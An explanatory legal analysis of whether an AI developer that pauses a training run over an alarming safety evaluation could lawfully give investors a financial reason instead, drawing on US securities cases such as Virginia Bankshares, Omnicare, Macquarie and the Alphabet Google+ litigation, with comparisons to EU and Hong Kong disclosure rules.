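A financial explanation meant to calm investors could alarm them more than the truth. "We postponed to keep spending in line with returns" suggests that the company expects disappointing returns from its next model. Investors already anxious about returns could take it as a sign that customers were buying less or that early versions of the model had turned out badly. A safety concern can also reduce a company's revenue, but it does not imply that customers have lost interest, and an alarming evaluation may even mean that the model is unusually capable.

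Investors would be more suspicious of a company with large fixed commitments. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its revenue growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts had reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Such a company needs better models to sell. If it delayed a model to save a few million dollars, investors could reasonably wonder whether something was wrong with the model.

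Amodei has also said that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay for them if demand is weak. If such a cautious company suddenly announced that it had to hold back on spending, investors would naturally infer that sales had fallen below even its pessimistic forecast. They would be more likely to believe that the company was being financially disciplined if it also reported strong sales, lowered its spending forecast and named the order it had cancelled.

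### Which pauses a financial reason fits

A financial reason fits best when the developer has not yet ordered the data centre or accelerators for its next model and decides not to. That decision involves large sums, and a lower spending forecast would support the claim. A financial reason also fits reasonably well when the developer gives up short-term rentals or moves accelerators to paying customers, if it can give figures. It fits very badly when the pause is a six-week delay on equipment the company already owns.

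A financial reason for holding back a finished model is self-contradictory, because the company loses sales every week it doesn't release the model. Serving the model uses computing power, so the company could argue that it would lose money on each customer, but then it would have to explain why it didn't raise the price. Restricting a model's internal use saves some computing power at most, and may slow the company's own engineers.

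Of the four measures Anthropic announced on 30 November, only the delay to pretraining could easily have passed for a budget decision. Anthropic's filings would have undermined even that claim, since its commitments had risen by $5.5 billion between 2 and 10 November.

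## False reasons, half-truths and silence under securities law

Investors would probably doubt that a company paused for six weeks to save money on machines it already owned. Giving them that reason could also be unlawful. The leading US cases concern a bank merger, a pharmacy company, fuel-oil tanks and a maker of heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, but they settle much of what the hypothetical company could legally say about its pause.

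### What Rule 10b-5 prohibits

Rule 10b-5, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, is the general US rule against securities fraud. Parts (a) and (c) prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices. Part (b) prohibits "any untrue statement of a material fact" and the omission of a material fact needed to keep the company's other statements from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably weigh it when deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. Investors who sue must also prove that the speaker meant to deceive them or was seriously reckless.

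The rule applies to public statements that investors could be expected to act on, so a remark on an earnings call or an essay on the chief executive's website can break it, just as a formal filing can.

Part (b) covers an omission only if it makes "statements made" misleading, so a company that says nothing does not break it. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored, among other things, a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued over its silence about the cap.

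The Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths, and only half-truths violate part (b). A pure omission is silence on a matter when nothing in the circumstances gives that silence a particular meaning. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out something the listener needs to know. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake commits a pure omission, while a child who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth.

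The justices did not decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, or whether parts (a) and (c) cover pure omissions. The second question could matter to a company that did more than stay silent, for instance by telling its staff to record the pause as a budget measure.

Declining to comment usually counts as silence. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied that it was in merger talks, or that it knew of any developments that would explain the trading in its shares, while talks were going on. The Supreme Court held that such denials can be fraudulent, but wrote that "no comment" statements are "generally the functional equivalent of silence". It added that "no comment" may amount to an admission if companies deny merger rumours whenever there are no talks and say "no comment" whenever there are. Similarly, if a developer had explained all its ordinary delays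 and then declined to explain one, this would not be unlawful, but people would guess that something was wrong.

### When directors give a false reason

*Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991) is the closest of these cases to the hypothetical one, because shareholders accused directors of hiding their reason for a decision. In December 1986 a bank holding company began a merger to remove the minority shareholders who owned 15% of one of its banks. An investment bank advised that $42 a share was a fair price, based on market quotations and unverified information from the holding company. The directors then asked the minority shareholders for their votes, although the law did not require it. They wrote that the board had approved the merger because it gave these shareholders an opportunity to get a "high value" for their shares.

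Sandberg, one of the shareholders, claimed that the directors had not believed this and had supported the merger to keep their seats on the board. A jury agreed that the statements were misleading. It found that she would have received $60 a share if her stock had been properly valued, and awarded her $18 a share.

The Supreme Court rejected the directors' argument that a reason or a belief is too indefinite to count as a statement of fact. It held that directors who give a reason make two factual claims, one that they acted for that reason and one about its subject, which here was the value of the shares. Courts can test both claims against evidence such as minutes, the directors' other statements and the surrounding facts. Sandberg had evidence that the bank's property was worth more than its books showed, that the holding company dominated the thin market in the shares, and that the bank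 was worth over $60 a share as a going concern.

The Court then asked what should happen if only the first assertion is false, as it would be if the directors had voted to save their seats but $42 really was a high price. It held that "disbelief or undisclosed motivation, standing alone" is not enough for liability. A plaintiff therefore has to prove both that the directors did not hold the stated belief or act for the stated reason and that their statement was false or misleading about its subject. The justices did not want lawsuits solely about what a director had secretly been thinking. They also expected few plaintiffs to lose because of this requirement, since a director who gives a false reason has usually misdescribed the subject as well.

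The directors also argued that shareholders had received enough accurate facts to see through the explanation. The Court accepted that accurate facts can make a misleading statement harmless, but only if they discredit it so obviously that there is no real risk of deception. It is not enough that a financial analyst could spot the conflict. The hypothetical company could not rely on its published accounts to correct a false reason, because even an analyst would struggle to work out from them what the pause had saved.

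The directors also complained that an honest explanation would have forced them to accuse themselves of a breach of duty. The Court replied in a footnote that it did not have to decide whether they were obliged to give reasons at all, but that the statement they did make "carried with it no option to deceive". A leader who finds the real reason awkward may be free to keep it private, but that does not make it lawful to invent another one.

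Sandberg still lost because the merger did not legally need the minority's votes, so she could not show that the misleading request for them had caused her loss. The case arose under a rule on shareholder votes, not Rule 10b-5, although the two rules prohibit misstatements in similar words.

### Opinions that mislead

A company might try to protect itself by expressing its reason as a belief. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, the Supreme Court (2015) held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

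The Court explained the limits of this protection with an imaginary chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If she knows that they rank second, she has misstated her own belief. If she attributes the resolution to a patented technology that the company does not have, she has misstated a supporting fact, even if her belief is sincere.

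An opinion can also mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company consulted lawyers and that they did not advise the opposite. But the company does not have to mention every fact that points the other way. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company can give its opinion without reporting those doubts.

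The alarming evaluation differs from the junior lawyer's doubts because the chief executive acted on it. Beginning statement A with "we believe" would not help much. A listener would take those words to mean that the speaker might be mistaken, but a chief executive is unlikely to be mistaken about why they postponed a training run a few days earlier.

### A false reason with a real saving

A good defence lawyer would argue that Statement A is about spending, and that spending did fall. The only falsehood, the lawyer would say, concerns the chief executive's state of mind, and *Virginia Bankshares* does not allow liability for that alone. Justice Scalia explained in a separate opinion that directors who say they accepted an offer because they believe its value is high are not liable for having had a different motive, unless the value was not high and they knew it. In *Omnicare* the Court applied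 the same exception to share offerings. In its example, a chief executive who thinks she is lying when she says her televisions have the highest resolution is not liable if they do.

This defence depends on what one takes statement A to be about. The bank's shareholders wanted to know whether $42 was a good price, and the board's reasons mattered mainly as evidence about that. Investors who hear that a training run is six weeks late want to know why, so the reason is the subject. The word "only" also rules out any other reason for the delay, which is untrue because the evaluation was one.

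The exception also fits poorly with the Court's explanation for it. The justices thought an opinion that happens to be correct was unlikely to harm anyone. But someone who buys shares after hearing statement A could lose a lot of money when the evaluation comes out, even if the company did save on electricity.

For a six-week pause, statement A is probably misleading about spending too. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the company saves about $8.5 million in electricity, less than a tenth of what its idle accelerators lose in value. That saving does little to keep "spending in line with returns". The company's defence would be stronger the more money the pause saved, even though its stated reason would still be false. Using the idle machines to replace short-term rentals would help, and cancelling an order for more machines would help more.

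Federal appeals courts have applied *Omnicare* to Rule 10b-5, but they describe the test differently. In *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required investors who allege a false opinion to show both that the speaker did not believe it and that it was objectively untrue. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, had written in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) that either an insincere opinion or an untrue supporting fact could be enough. The Second Circuit's wording seems more favorable to investors, though the Supreme Court's exception for insincere opinions that happen to be correct would presumably still apply there.

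One case concerned the accounting value of a business and the other the chances of a drug's approval, so neither was about a company's reason for a decision. *Berg v. First American Bankshares*, a 1986 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, is closer. It held that once a company purports to disclose the factors it considered, it must "portray them accurately", and the Supreme Court cited this in *Virginia Bankshares*. The ruling helps investors, but it does not settle what happens when the stated reason is false but the saving is real.

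### Rules that can require a company to speak

Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, requires management to discuss the company's results in its annual and quarterly reports. The discussion must cover "known trends or uncertainties" reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. It must also cover known events reasonably likely to materially change the company's liquidity, according to the SEC staff manual reproduced in Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations*. The law firm Pillsbury also lists events likely to cause a material change in the relationship between costs and revenues.

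A saving of $8.5 million would be far below these thresholds at a large developer. The delay's effect on revenue might reach them if the company's growth depends on having a new model to sell. The company would then have to discuss the delay, but it could perhaps describe the effect without explaining the cause. Leaving out the cause becomes difficult when it determines how long the delay will last. If the run cannot start until engineers have fixed a dangerous behaviour that they do not yet understand, "six weeks" is a guess, and investors can't assess the uncertainty without knowing about the problem.

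Item 303 applies to periodic reports, so a short pause could begin and end between two of them. Investors also have limited power to enforce it. The Justice Department argued in *Macquarie* that a breach of Item 303 could support a fraud claim, but the Supreme Court held that it could do so under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission made another statement misleading. The SEC can still enforce the item directly.

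Item 105 requires a company to describe the material factors that make an investment in it risky. Companies usually warn that an event could happen, which can mislead investors if it already has. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over quarterly reports in which Google's parent said its risk factors had not materially changed. According to the complaint, Google had by then discovered a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+, and decided not to disclose it. In 2023, the same court took a similar view of Facebook's warnings about misuse of user data. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the question.

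The hypothetical company would run the same risk if it warned that its models "could" show dangerous capabilities that "might" delay its work, when dangerous capabilities in one model had just delayed it. Anthropic's October prospectus was more direct because it reported an actual delay.

Item 105 may change. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the SEC's chairman invited proposals for revising the whole regulation to focus on material information. According to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026), he considers risk factors too long and defensive, and one idea is to standardize the baseline risks. That might shorten the warnings, but Rule 10b-5, a separate rule, would still prohibit half-truths.

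Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement for a share offering, is stricter. The Supreme Court summarized how it works in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Buyers can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) without proving intent to deceive. They can sue over false statements, half-truths and omissions of facts that the rules required the company to state. Silence that would be a pure omission under Rule 10b-5 can therefore create liability if it breaches Item 303 or 105 in a registration statement.

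Liability under Section 11 depends on whether a company's registration statement was accurate and complete when it took effect. A company that decides on a pause a week later does not violate Section 11. A claim over Anthropic's November delay would therefore depend on what the company had already decided or knew when its registration statement took effect, which the 30 November announcement does not show.

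A listed company can become liable under Section 11 again by selling more shares or bonds. Many companies register these sales on Form S-3, a short form that incorporates their regular SEC reports, so a false reason in a quarterly report can become part of an offering document. Newly listed companies currently have to wait 12 months before using the form, but a May 2026 proposal described in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Capital Markets Framework* would let them use it immediately.

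Nasdaq's rules require listed companies, except in unusual circumstances, to disclose promptly any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares. Under the New York Stock Exchange's manual, which the Supreme Court cited in *Basic*, a company could delay disclosure for a valid business purpose if it could keep the information secure. Investors generally cannot sue over a breach of exchange rules, but the exchange can discipline the company. If the evaluation is material, executives who know of it must not trade the company's shares until it is public.

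### Why the protection for forecasts does not help

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection for their forecasts. In a private lawsuit, a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also not liable if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Forward-looking statements include projections of revenue or capital spending and management's plans for future operations.

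"We postponed the run to control spending" is a claim about a decision the company has already made, so its truth does not depend on later events, unlike a forecast such as "We expect to spend less this quarter." In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a case about production targets for the Model 3 car, the Ninth Circuit held that the legal protection for forecasts does not extend to a concrete claim about a current or past fact, even if the claim accompanies a plan. The protection also does not apply to statements made in an initial public offering or to enforcement by the SEC.

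### The four statements

Statement A ("We postponed only to keep spending in line with returns") is probably unlawful. It is false about why the company acted, and for a six-week pause it is also misleading about spending. Deleting "only" would remove the explicit denial of other reasons, but the company would still be giving cost as its reason when its actual motive was safety. Most of the uncertainty concerns pauses that save a lot of money, where a court could decide that the company had lied only about its motive. If either cost or safety alone would have caused the pause, the dispute would be over whether the statement without "only" was a half-truth.

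A court's view of statement B ("The postponement will lower spending this quarter") is much harder to predict. The best precedent for the company is *Brody v. Transitional Hospitals* (2002), in which a hospital company announced a share buyback without mentioning that it had received takeover interest. The Ninth Circuit found that the announcement was not misleading, because it did not suggest that there had been no such interest. By the same reasoning, a sentence about spending need not mention a safety evaluation. Investors would rely on the Second Circuit's principle, quoted in *Macquarie*, that a company that speaks on a topic has "a duty to tell the whole truth" about it, and would argue that the topic here was the postponement.

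Whether B is misleading would probably depend on the setting. In a list of items affecting the quarter's spending, B is ordinary financial information. As the answer to an analyst who asks why the run is late, it is very likely a half-truth, since the analyst will take it as the reason. The small size of the saving makes this worse, because a large developer would not normally announce such a minor saving and listeners will assume that the company is trying to explain something. B is at least partly a forecast, so the company could claim the 1995 protection, but the misleading part is the implied reason for a decision it has already made.

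Statement C ("The run will start later") is usually lawful under Rule 10b-5, because it gives no reason and implies none. It stops being safe if an executive adds that the delay is routine or denies a rumour about the evaluation. If the company had recently told investors that its tests had found nothing serious, and this was already wrong, it would probably have to correct the statement. Courts disagree about whether a company has to update a statement that was right at the time but later became outdated. C is also a poor choice if the company is about to sell shares or publish a quarterly report in which Item 303 or 105 requires more disclosure. Because "later" implies that the company still expects to start the run, that should be true.

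Statement D, which gives the safety concern first and the cost second, carries the least legal risk of the four if cost influenced the decision. If cost did not, D also contains a false reason, though a less harmful one than A's because investors still learn about the safety concern. The company can avoid the problem by describing the lower spending as a result of the pause, not as a reason for it.

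The company must also describe the safety concern fairly. Calling an alarming result "additional testing" could itself be a half-truth. But the company doesn't have to publish the evaluation, and it can leave out technical details that would help an attacker, as long as what it does say gives investors an accurate idea of how serious the problem is.

### Listings in the European Union and Hong Kong

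A developer listed in the European Union would find it much harder to stay silent. The Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information as soon as possible, meaning precise information that is not yet public and is likely to have a significant effect on the share price. The company can delay publication if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. Under amendments that apply from June 2026, the undisclosed information must also not conflict with the company's latest public communication on the same matter. The amendments also remove the duty to disclose the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, so a developer could probably keep an evaluation private while deciding what to do about it. If it then announced the pause and gave a financial reason, the evaluation would conflict with the announcement,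 and the developer could no longer lawfully delay publishing it. The regulation separately prohibits market manipulation, which includes spreading false or misleading signals about a share.

In Hong Kong, where Alibaba and Tencent are listed, the Securities and Futures Ordinance similarly requires a listed company to disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. Incomplete proposals and trade secrets are exempt as long as the information stays confidential. Details of an evaluation might count as a trade secret, but the postponement of the company's next major model probably would not. A materially false or misleading disclosure can also breach the duty if an officer knew it was false or misleading or was negligent about it, whereas Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness. A tribunal can fine the company and its directors up to HK$8 million each. Statement A would therefore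 be at least as risky in Hong Kong as in New York, and statement C would be lawful only if the reason for the delay was not inside information or fell within an exception.

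## What investors or regulators would have to prove

Even if statement A is misleading, investors who sue over it have more to prove. Judge Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, the Google+ case, listed six elements of a typical private claim under Rule 10b-5:

- a material misrepresentation or omission
- scienter, the legal term for intent to deceive or serious recklessness
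- a connection between the misrepresentation and the purchase or sale of a security
- reliance on the misrepresentation
- economic loss
- loss causation, meaning that the deception caused the loss

If the financial reason was a deliberate cover story, intent is probably the easiest of these elements to prove once investors have the company's internal messages. Loss is harder to prove, and many people who lost money would have no claim.

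### Would the alarming evaluation be material?

The basic test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder votes. An omission is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably have thought that the missing fact "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available. The justices worried that too low a standard could lead managers to bury shareholders in trivia. The Supreme Court adopted the same test for Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson*, the case about denied merger talks.

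*Basic* helps the company in one respect, because the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view that merger talks become material once a company denies them. A lie about something immaterial is not securities fraud, so investors could not win just by showing that the company invented a cover story. They would have to show that either the evaluation or the claim about spending was material.

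*Basic* requires courts to weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. Being bought is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so merger talks can be material even at a stage when most talks fail. To judge the probability, a court looks at what the company's leaders did, such as whether the board passed resolutions or instructed investment bankers.

An alarming evaluation is uncertain in much the same way. Suppose the hypothetical company is worth $500 billion, and its evaluators see a 10% chance that the dangerous behaviour is real and hard to fix, which would delay the model by a year and reduce the company's value by 20%. The expected loss is 10% × 20% = 2% of the company's value, or $10 billion. With a 1% chance of a 5% loss, it is $250 million. The Supreme Court did not set a threshold or tell judges to multiply, but most investors would want to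 know about the first risk, and the company could reasonably argue that the second was too small to matter.

The pause is good evidence that the evaluation was important. A chief executive who leaves 100,000 accelerators idle for six weeks has taken the result seriously, much as a board does when it hires bankers. The company could reply that it reacts cautiously to every worrying test, that developers often publish such results, and that six weeks is a short delay. It could also point out that Anthropic's shares rose after Anthropic announced a safety delay, although Anthropic had not reported a specific alarming result and other news was moving its shares.

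Fixing the problem during the pause would not help the company's defense much, because the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality* tells jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement. According to the complaint against Alphabet, Google discovered in spring 2018 that a bug had exposed private Google+ profile data to outside developers for three years. It had only two weeks of activity logs, so it could not determine how many people had misused the data. Alphabet tried a similar defense, arguing that it had fixed the bug before filing its reports, that no user had come to harm and that its revenue was growing.

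The Ninth Circuit held that the omission could still be material, because Google's business depended on users' trust. It also relied on an internal memo in which Google's legal and policy staff allegedly warned that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. If the hypothetical company's staff wrote a similar memo about how regulators and investors would react to the evaluation, it would greatly help the plaintiffs.

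### A safety problem that investors already knew about

The total mix includes what investors already know, which makes General Motors' withdrawal from robotaxis very different from the hypothetical case. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The driverless car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

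There is no reason to think this explanation was false. Cruise had been expensive for years, and the accident had probably made it more expensive by delaying its return to the road, so the cost and safety reasons overlapped. Investors had also known about the accident for over a year. A shareholder who claimed that General Motors had hidden a safety problem behind a budget decision would struggle to name a material fact the company had left out.

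The omission that got Cruise into trouble was about the accident itself. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, which did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Intent, and whether a good purpose is a defence

Many fraud cases fail because the speaker may have honestly believed a statement that turned out to be wrong. This defence suits an optimistic sales forecast, but a chief executive who postpones a training run because of a safety evaluation and then says cost was the only reason knows that the statement is false. The defence is more plausible if cost alone would also have led to the pause, because the executive may then have sincerely thought of it as a budget decision.

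The investors' main difficulty is getting evidence early enough. Under the 1995 Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, their complaint must contain specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, and that inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors usually have to pass this test before they can demand internal documents. If they know only that the run was late and the saving was small, the judge may well decide that the company was being careful with money. But if they have a message in which the chief executive discusses what to tell the market instead of the truth, they should pass easily.

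In the Google+ case, the investors alleged that Pichai had read the memo and approved a plan to conceal the problem. They did not directly allege that Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive at the time, had read it before signing the company's quarterly reports. The court inferred that Page knew, because Pichai reported to him and was unlikely to have hidden such a serious problem from him. It also rejected Alphabet's argument that the complaint was too weak without confidential witnesses or suspicious share sales by executives. The alleged motive was to "buy time" while Facebook was under scrutiny over its handling of user data. Ikuta treated this as a sign of intent, and a developer that tries to get through a six-week pause by giving a financial reason is also buying time.

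Having the finance chief make the statement would not protect the company either. The finance chief might sincerely believe it, but in the Ninth Circuit a company can be liable based on what its senior controlling officers knew. A finance chief who knows the reason is false and passes it on to investors to defraud them can be personally liable, even if someone else chose the wording.

A good purpose, such as preventing a panic or making it easier for rivals to slow down, would not be a defence for a chief executive who lied about the reason for a pause. Scienter concerns the intent to mislead investors, and a person can have that intent without wanting to harm them or get rich. The lie would serve its purpose only if investors believed it, so an email explaining that purpose would help to prove the intent to deceive.

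The best counterargument comes from *Flamm v. Eberstadt* (1987), in which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reasoned that a company does not commit fraud by acting "in a way that makes investors better off". But the court was defending silence during merger talks, not false statements about them. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court found the benefits of secrecy irrelevant to materiality, and wrote that only Congress could create an exception for cases where following the disclosure rules is "bad for business". Neither passage is about scienter, but it is hard to imagine a court creating an exception for lies that are good for the world, since the people who paid too much for their shares would not be the ones who benefited.

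A good motive could still matter in practice. If the other evidence is thin, the lack of personal gain makes it less likely that the executive meant to deceive. It might also persuade a regulator to ask for a smaller penalty.

### Investors who never heard the statement

Under *Basic*, investors who never listened to a company's earnings call can show reliance if its shares trade in a well-developed market. Public statements affect the price in such a market, so the court presumes that anyone who trades at that price relies indirectly on those statements.

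The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the share price. For example, if analysts had worked out that the pause saved only about $8.5 million and ignored the company's explanation, the company could argue that it deceived no one. However, a flat share price does not prove that the statement had no effect, because the false reason may have prevented a fall. Several appeals courts allow investors to make this argument.

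### Who could claim after a 12% fall

Suppose the company's shares trade at $100. They rise 3% to $103 when the company announces that it has postponed the run to control spending, and stay there for a month. Then a newspaper publishes the evaluation and the chief executive's messages about it. The article is the corrective disclosure, the event through which investors learn that an earlier statement was misleading. The shares fall 12%, or $12.36, to $90.64.

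| Investor | Change in value per share | Claim under Rule 10b-5? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought at $100 before the announcement and still holds | Down $9.36 | No, because this investor did not trade after the false statement |
| Bought at $103 and held until the truth came out | Down $12.36 | Yes |
| Bought at $103 and sold at $103 before the truth came out | None | No, because there was no loss |
| Bought at $100 and sold at $103 | Up $3 | No, because the deception raised the sale price |
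| Bought at $90.64 after the truth came out | None | No |

In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court limited private suits under Rule 10b-5 to people who bought or sold securities, so the long-term shareholder in the first row has no claim. It is not enough that the shareholder might have sold if the company had told the truth.

The trader in the third row overpaid but sold at the same inflated price. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, quotes the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo*, which held that "an inflated purchase price will not itself constitute" the loss that investors must prove. Buyers would also have no loss to claim if the shares rose when the truth came out, perhaps because investors were relieved that the company was not short of money.

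### How the company would divide the fall

The investor in the second row lost $12.36 per share. The company would argue that lying about the evaluation caused only a small part of that loss, because the lie did not make the model dangerous and the danger would have lowered the company's value anyway. The investor would reply that nobody would have paid $103 a share if they had known about the danger.

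To settle this, economists on each side estimate what the shares would have cost without the deception. The difference between that price and $103 is the amount that the investor overpaid. It depends on what one assumes the company would have said instead. These prices are made up:

| What the company would have said | Price of the shares | Overpayment per share | Total for 100 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
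| Nothing, and nobody would have noticed the delay | $100 | $3 | $300 million |
| Statement C: "The run will start later" | $99 | $4 | $400 million |
| Statement D: the safety concern and the cost | $95 | $8 | $800 million |

The company would prefer one of the first two rows, arguing that it had no duty to reveal the evaluation and could lawfully have given no reason. The investors would use the third row, because once the company gave a reason, it had to be a true one. The investors' comparison seems fairer if an analyst had asked why the run was late, while the company's is stronger if it could easily have avoided the subject.

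Even if investors overpaid by $8, as they claim, $4.36 of the fall is left unexplained. Some of that might be due to other news that day, and economists would estimate how much from movements in the market and in similar companies' shares. The rest might reflect lost trust in the management, or the expected cost of lawsuits and fines. Investors would argue that the lie caused this loss too. The company would reply that these problems did not exist when the investors bought their shares, so they could not have overpaid because of them.

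The 1995 Act also limits damages if the shares recover. An investor cannot claim more than the difference between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the correction. If the average is $97, an investor who paid $103 can claim at most $6 per share, even if the overpayment was $8.

Alphabet's share price shows how hard it can be to separate these effects. According to the complaint, the shares fell $11.91 on 8 October 2018, when the Wall Street Journal published its story about Google+, then $10.75 on 9 October and $53.01 on 10 October. The Nasdaq Composite also dropped about 4% on 10 October, so Alphabet could have blamed much of the largest fall on the market.

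No court decided how much of the fall the deception had caused, because the parties settled. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2024) approved a settlement in which Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million without admitting liability. Only people who had bought shares between 23 April 2018 and 30 April 2019 could claim. The payment comes to about $3 for each of an estimated 113.85 million damaged shares, before $66.5 million in lawyers' fees. Both sides accepted this amount to avoid a trial, so it does not show how much the investors lost.

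### A drugmaker's restructuring and an undisclosed death

A July 2025 case at the drugmaker Sarepta Therapeutics resembles the worked example, though there is no evidence that the company gave a false reason. After the market closed on 16 July, Sarepta (2025) announced a "strategic restructuring" that would cut about 500 jobs and save about $400 million a year. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pivots to siRNA and lays off 500 staffers* reports that the restructuring would end most of the company's gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. A 51-year-old man who had received one of these therapies in a trial had died after acute liver failure, but Sarepta did not mention his death in the announcement. The trade publication BioCentury broke the news late the next day (MedCity News (2025)).

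Sarepta's shares rose 19.5% on 17 July, from $18.38 to $21.97, and opened at $17.00 the next morning (Clinical Trials Arena, *Third gene therapy death sends Sarepta shares lower*). They closed that day down $7.89, or 36%, according to *Sarepta Therapeutics (SRPT) Tanks 36% After 3rd Patient Death* (2025), a press release from Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors.

Sarepta's chief executive, Douglas Ingram, told investors that the company had left out the death "because it was neither material nor central to the topics at hand" (BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*). Analysts on the call were unconvinced. In its *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025), Sarepta wrote that it had reported the death to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 3 July and had also informed clinicians and leaders of patient groups.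 It added that the therapy involved differed in dose and manufacturing from Elevidys, its main commercial gene therapy. Two teenage boys had died earlier that year after receiving Elevidys.

The fall suggests that investors considered the death important, but it doesn't show that the death was the reason for ending the programme. Saving $400 million a year is a substantial reason in itself. The share movements are also hard to interpret. Sarepta announced the cost cuts alongside quarterly product revenue of $513 million and its agreement to add the FDA's strongest type of warning to the Elevidys label, so investors were not reacting only to the cuts. The FDA halted the company's limb-girdle trials on the evening of 18 July, and some of that day's fall may have come from investors who expected the regulator to act.

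Investors have sued Sarepta, mainly over its drug Elevidys. They accuse the company of misleading them about the drug's safety risks, according to *Sarepta Therapeutics, Inc.*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check. In March 2026, Sarepta asked the court to dismiss the case.

### What the SEC would have to prove

The SEC does not have to show that anyone relied on statement A or lost money because of it, so it could sue even if the share price never moved, or rose when the truth came out. It would still have to prove that the statement was misleading and material and, under Rule 10b-5, it would have to prove scienter, as private investors do. If the company made the statement while selling shares or bonds, the SEC could also sue under the parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act that require only negligence.

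The SEC also has an advantage over private investors because it can demand testimony and documents, such as meeting minutes and the chief executive's messages, before it decides whether to sue. Private investors may suspect that a company invented its reason but lack the evidence to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

The McDonald's case is a useful precedent because it concerned the public explanation for a corporate decision. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, in November 2019 over an inappropriate relationship with an employee. The separation agreement treated the dismissal as "without cause", so Easterbrook kept shares and options he would otherwise have lost. In July 2020 the company discovered that he had not disclosed other improper relationships with employees.

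The SEC (2023) found that Easterbrook had broken the anti-fraud rules, and that he knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that his silence inside the company would affect what McDonald's told investors about his departure and pay. Without admitting or denying the findings, he agreed to a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC did not have to prove that shareholders had lost anything.

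The SEC treated McDonald's more leniently. It accused the company of failing to tell shareholders that it had used its discretion in treating the dismissal as without cause, but not of fraud. The agreement was worth more than $40 million. The company paid no penalty because it had cooperated and recovered the money from Easterbrook. Two of the SEC's commissioners, Peirce and Uyeda (2023), objected even to this charge, arguing that the SEC was applying a "novel interpretation" of its executive pay rules without warning companies first.

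Because both parties settled, no court tested the SEC's reasoning. Easterbrook also hid misconduct and stood to gain financially, while the hypothetical chief executive hides a decision that many people would admire. But the case shows that an executive can be liable for misleading investors through the company's own disclosures. If the chief executive told the board and its lawyers that the pause was purely about cost, and they published that explanation in good faith, the SEC might pursue the chief executive and go easier on the company. If the directors helped to invent the explanation, the company would probably not get the same leniency.

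## AI safety laws and how a concealed reason could come out

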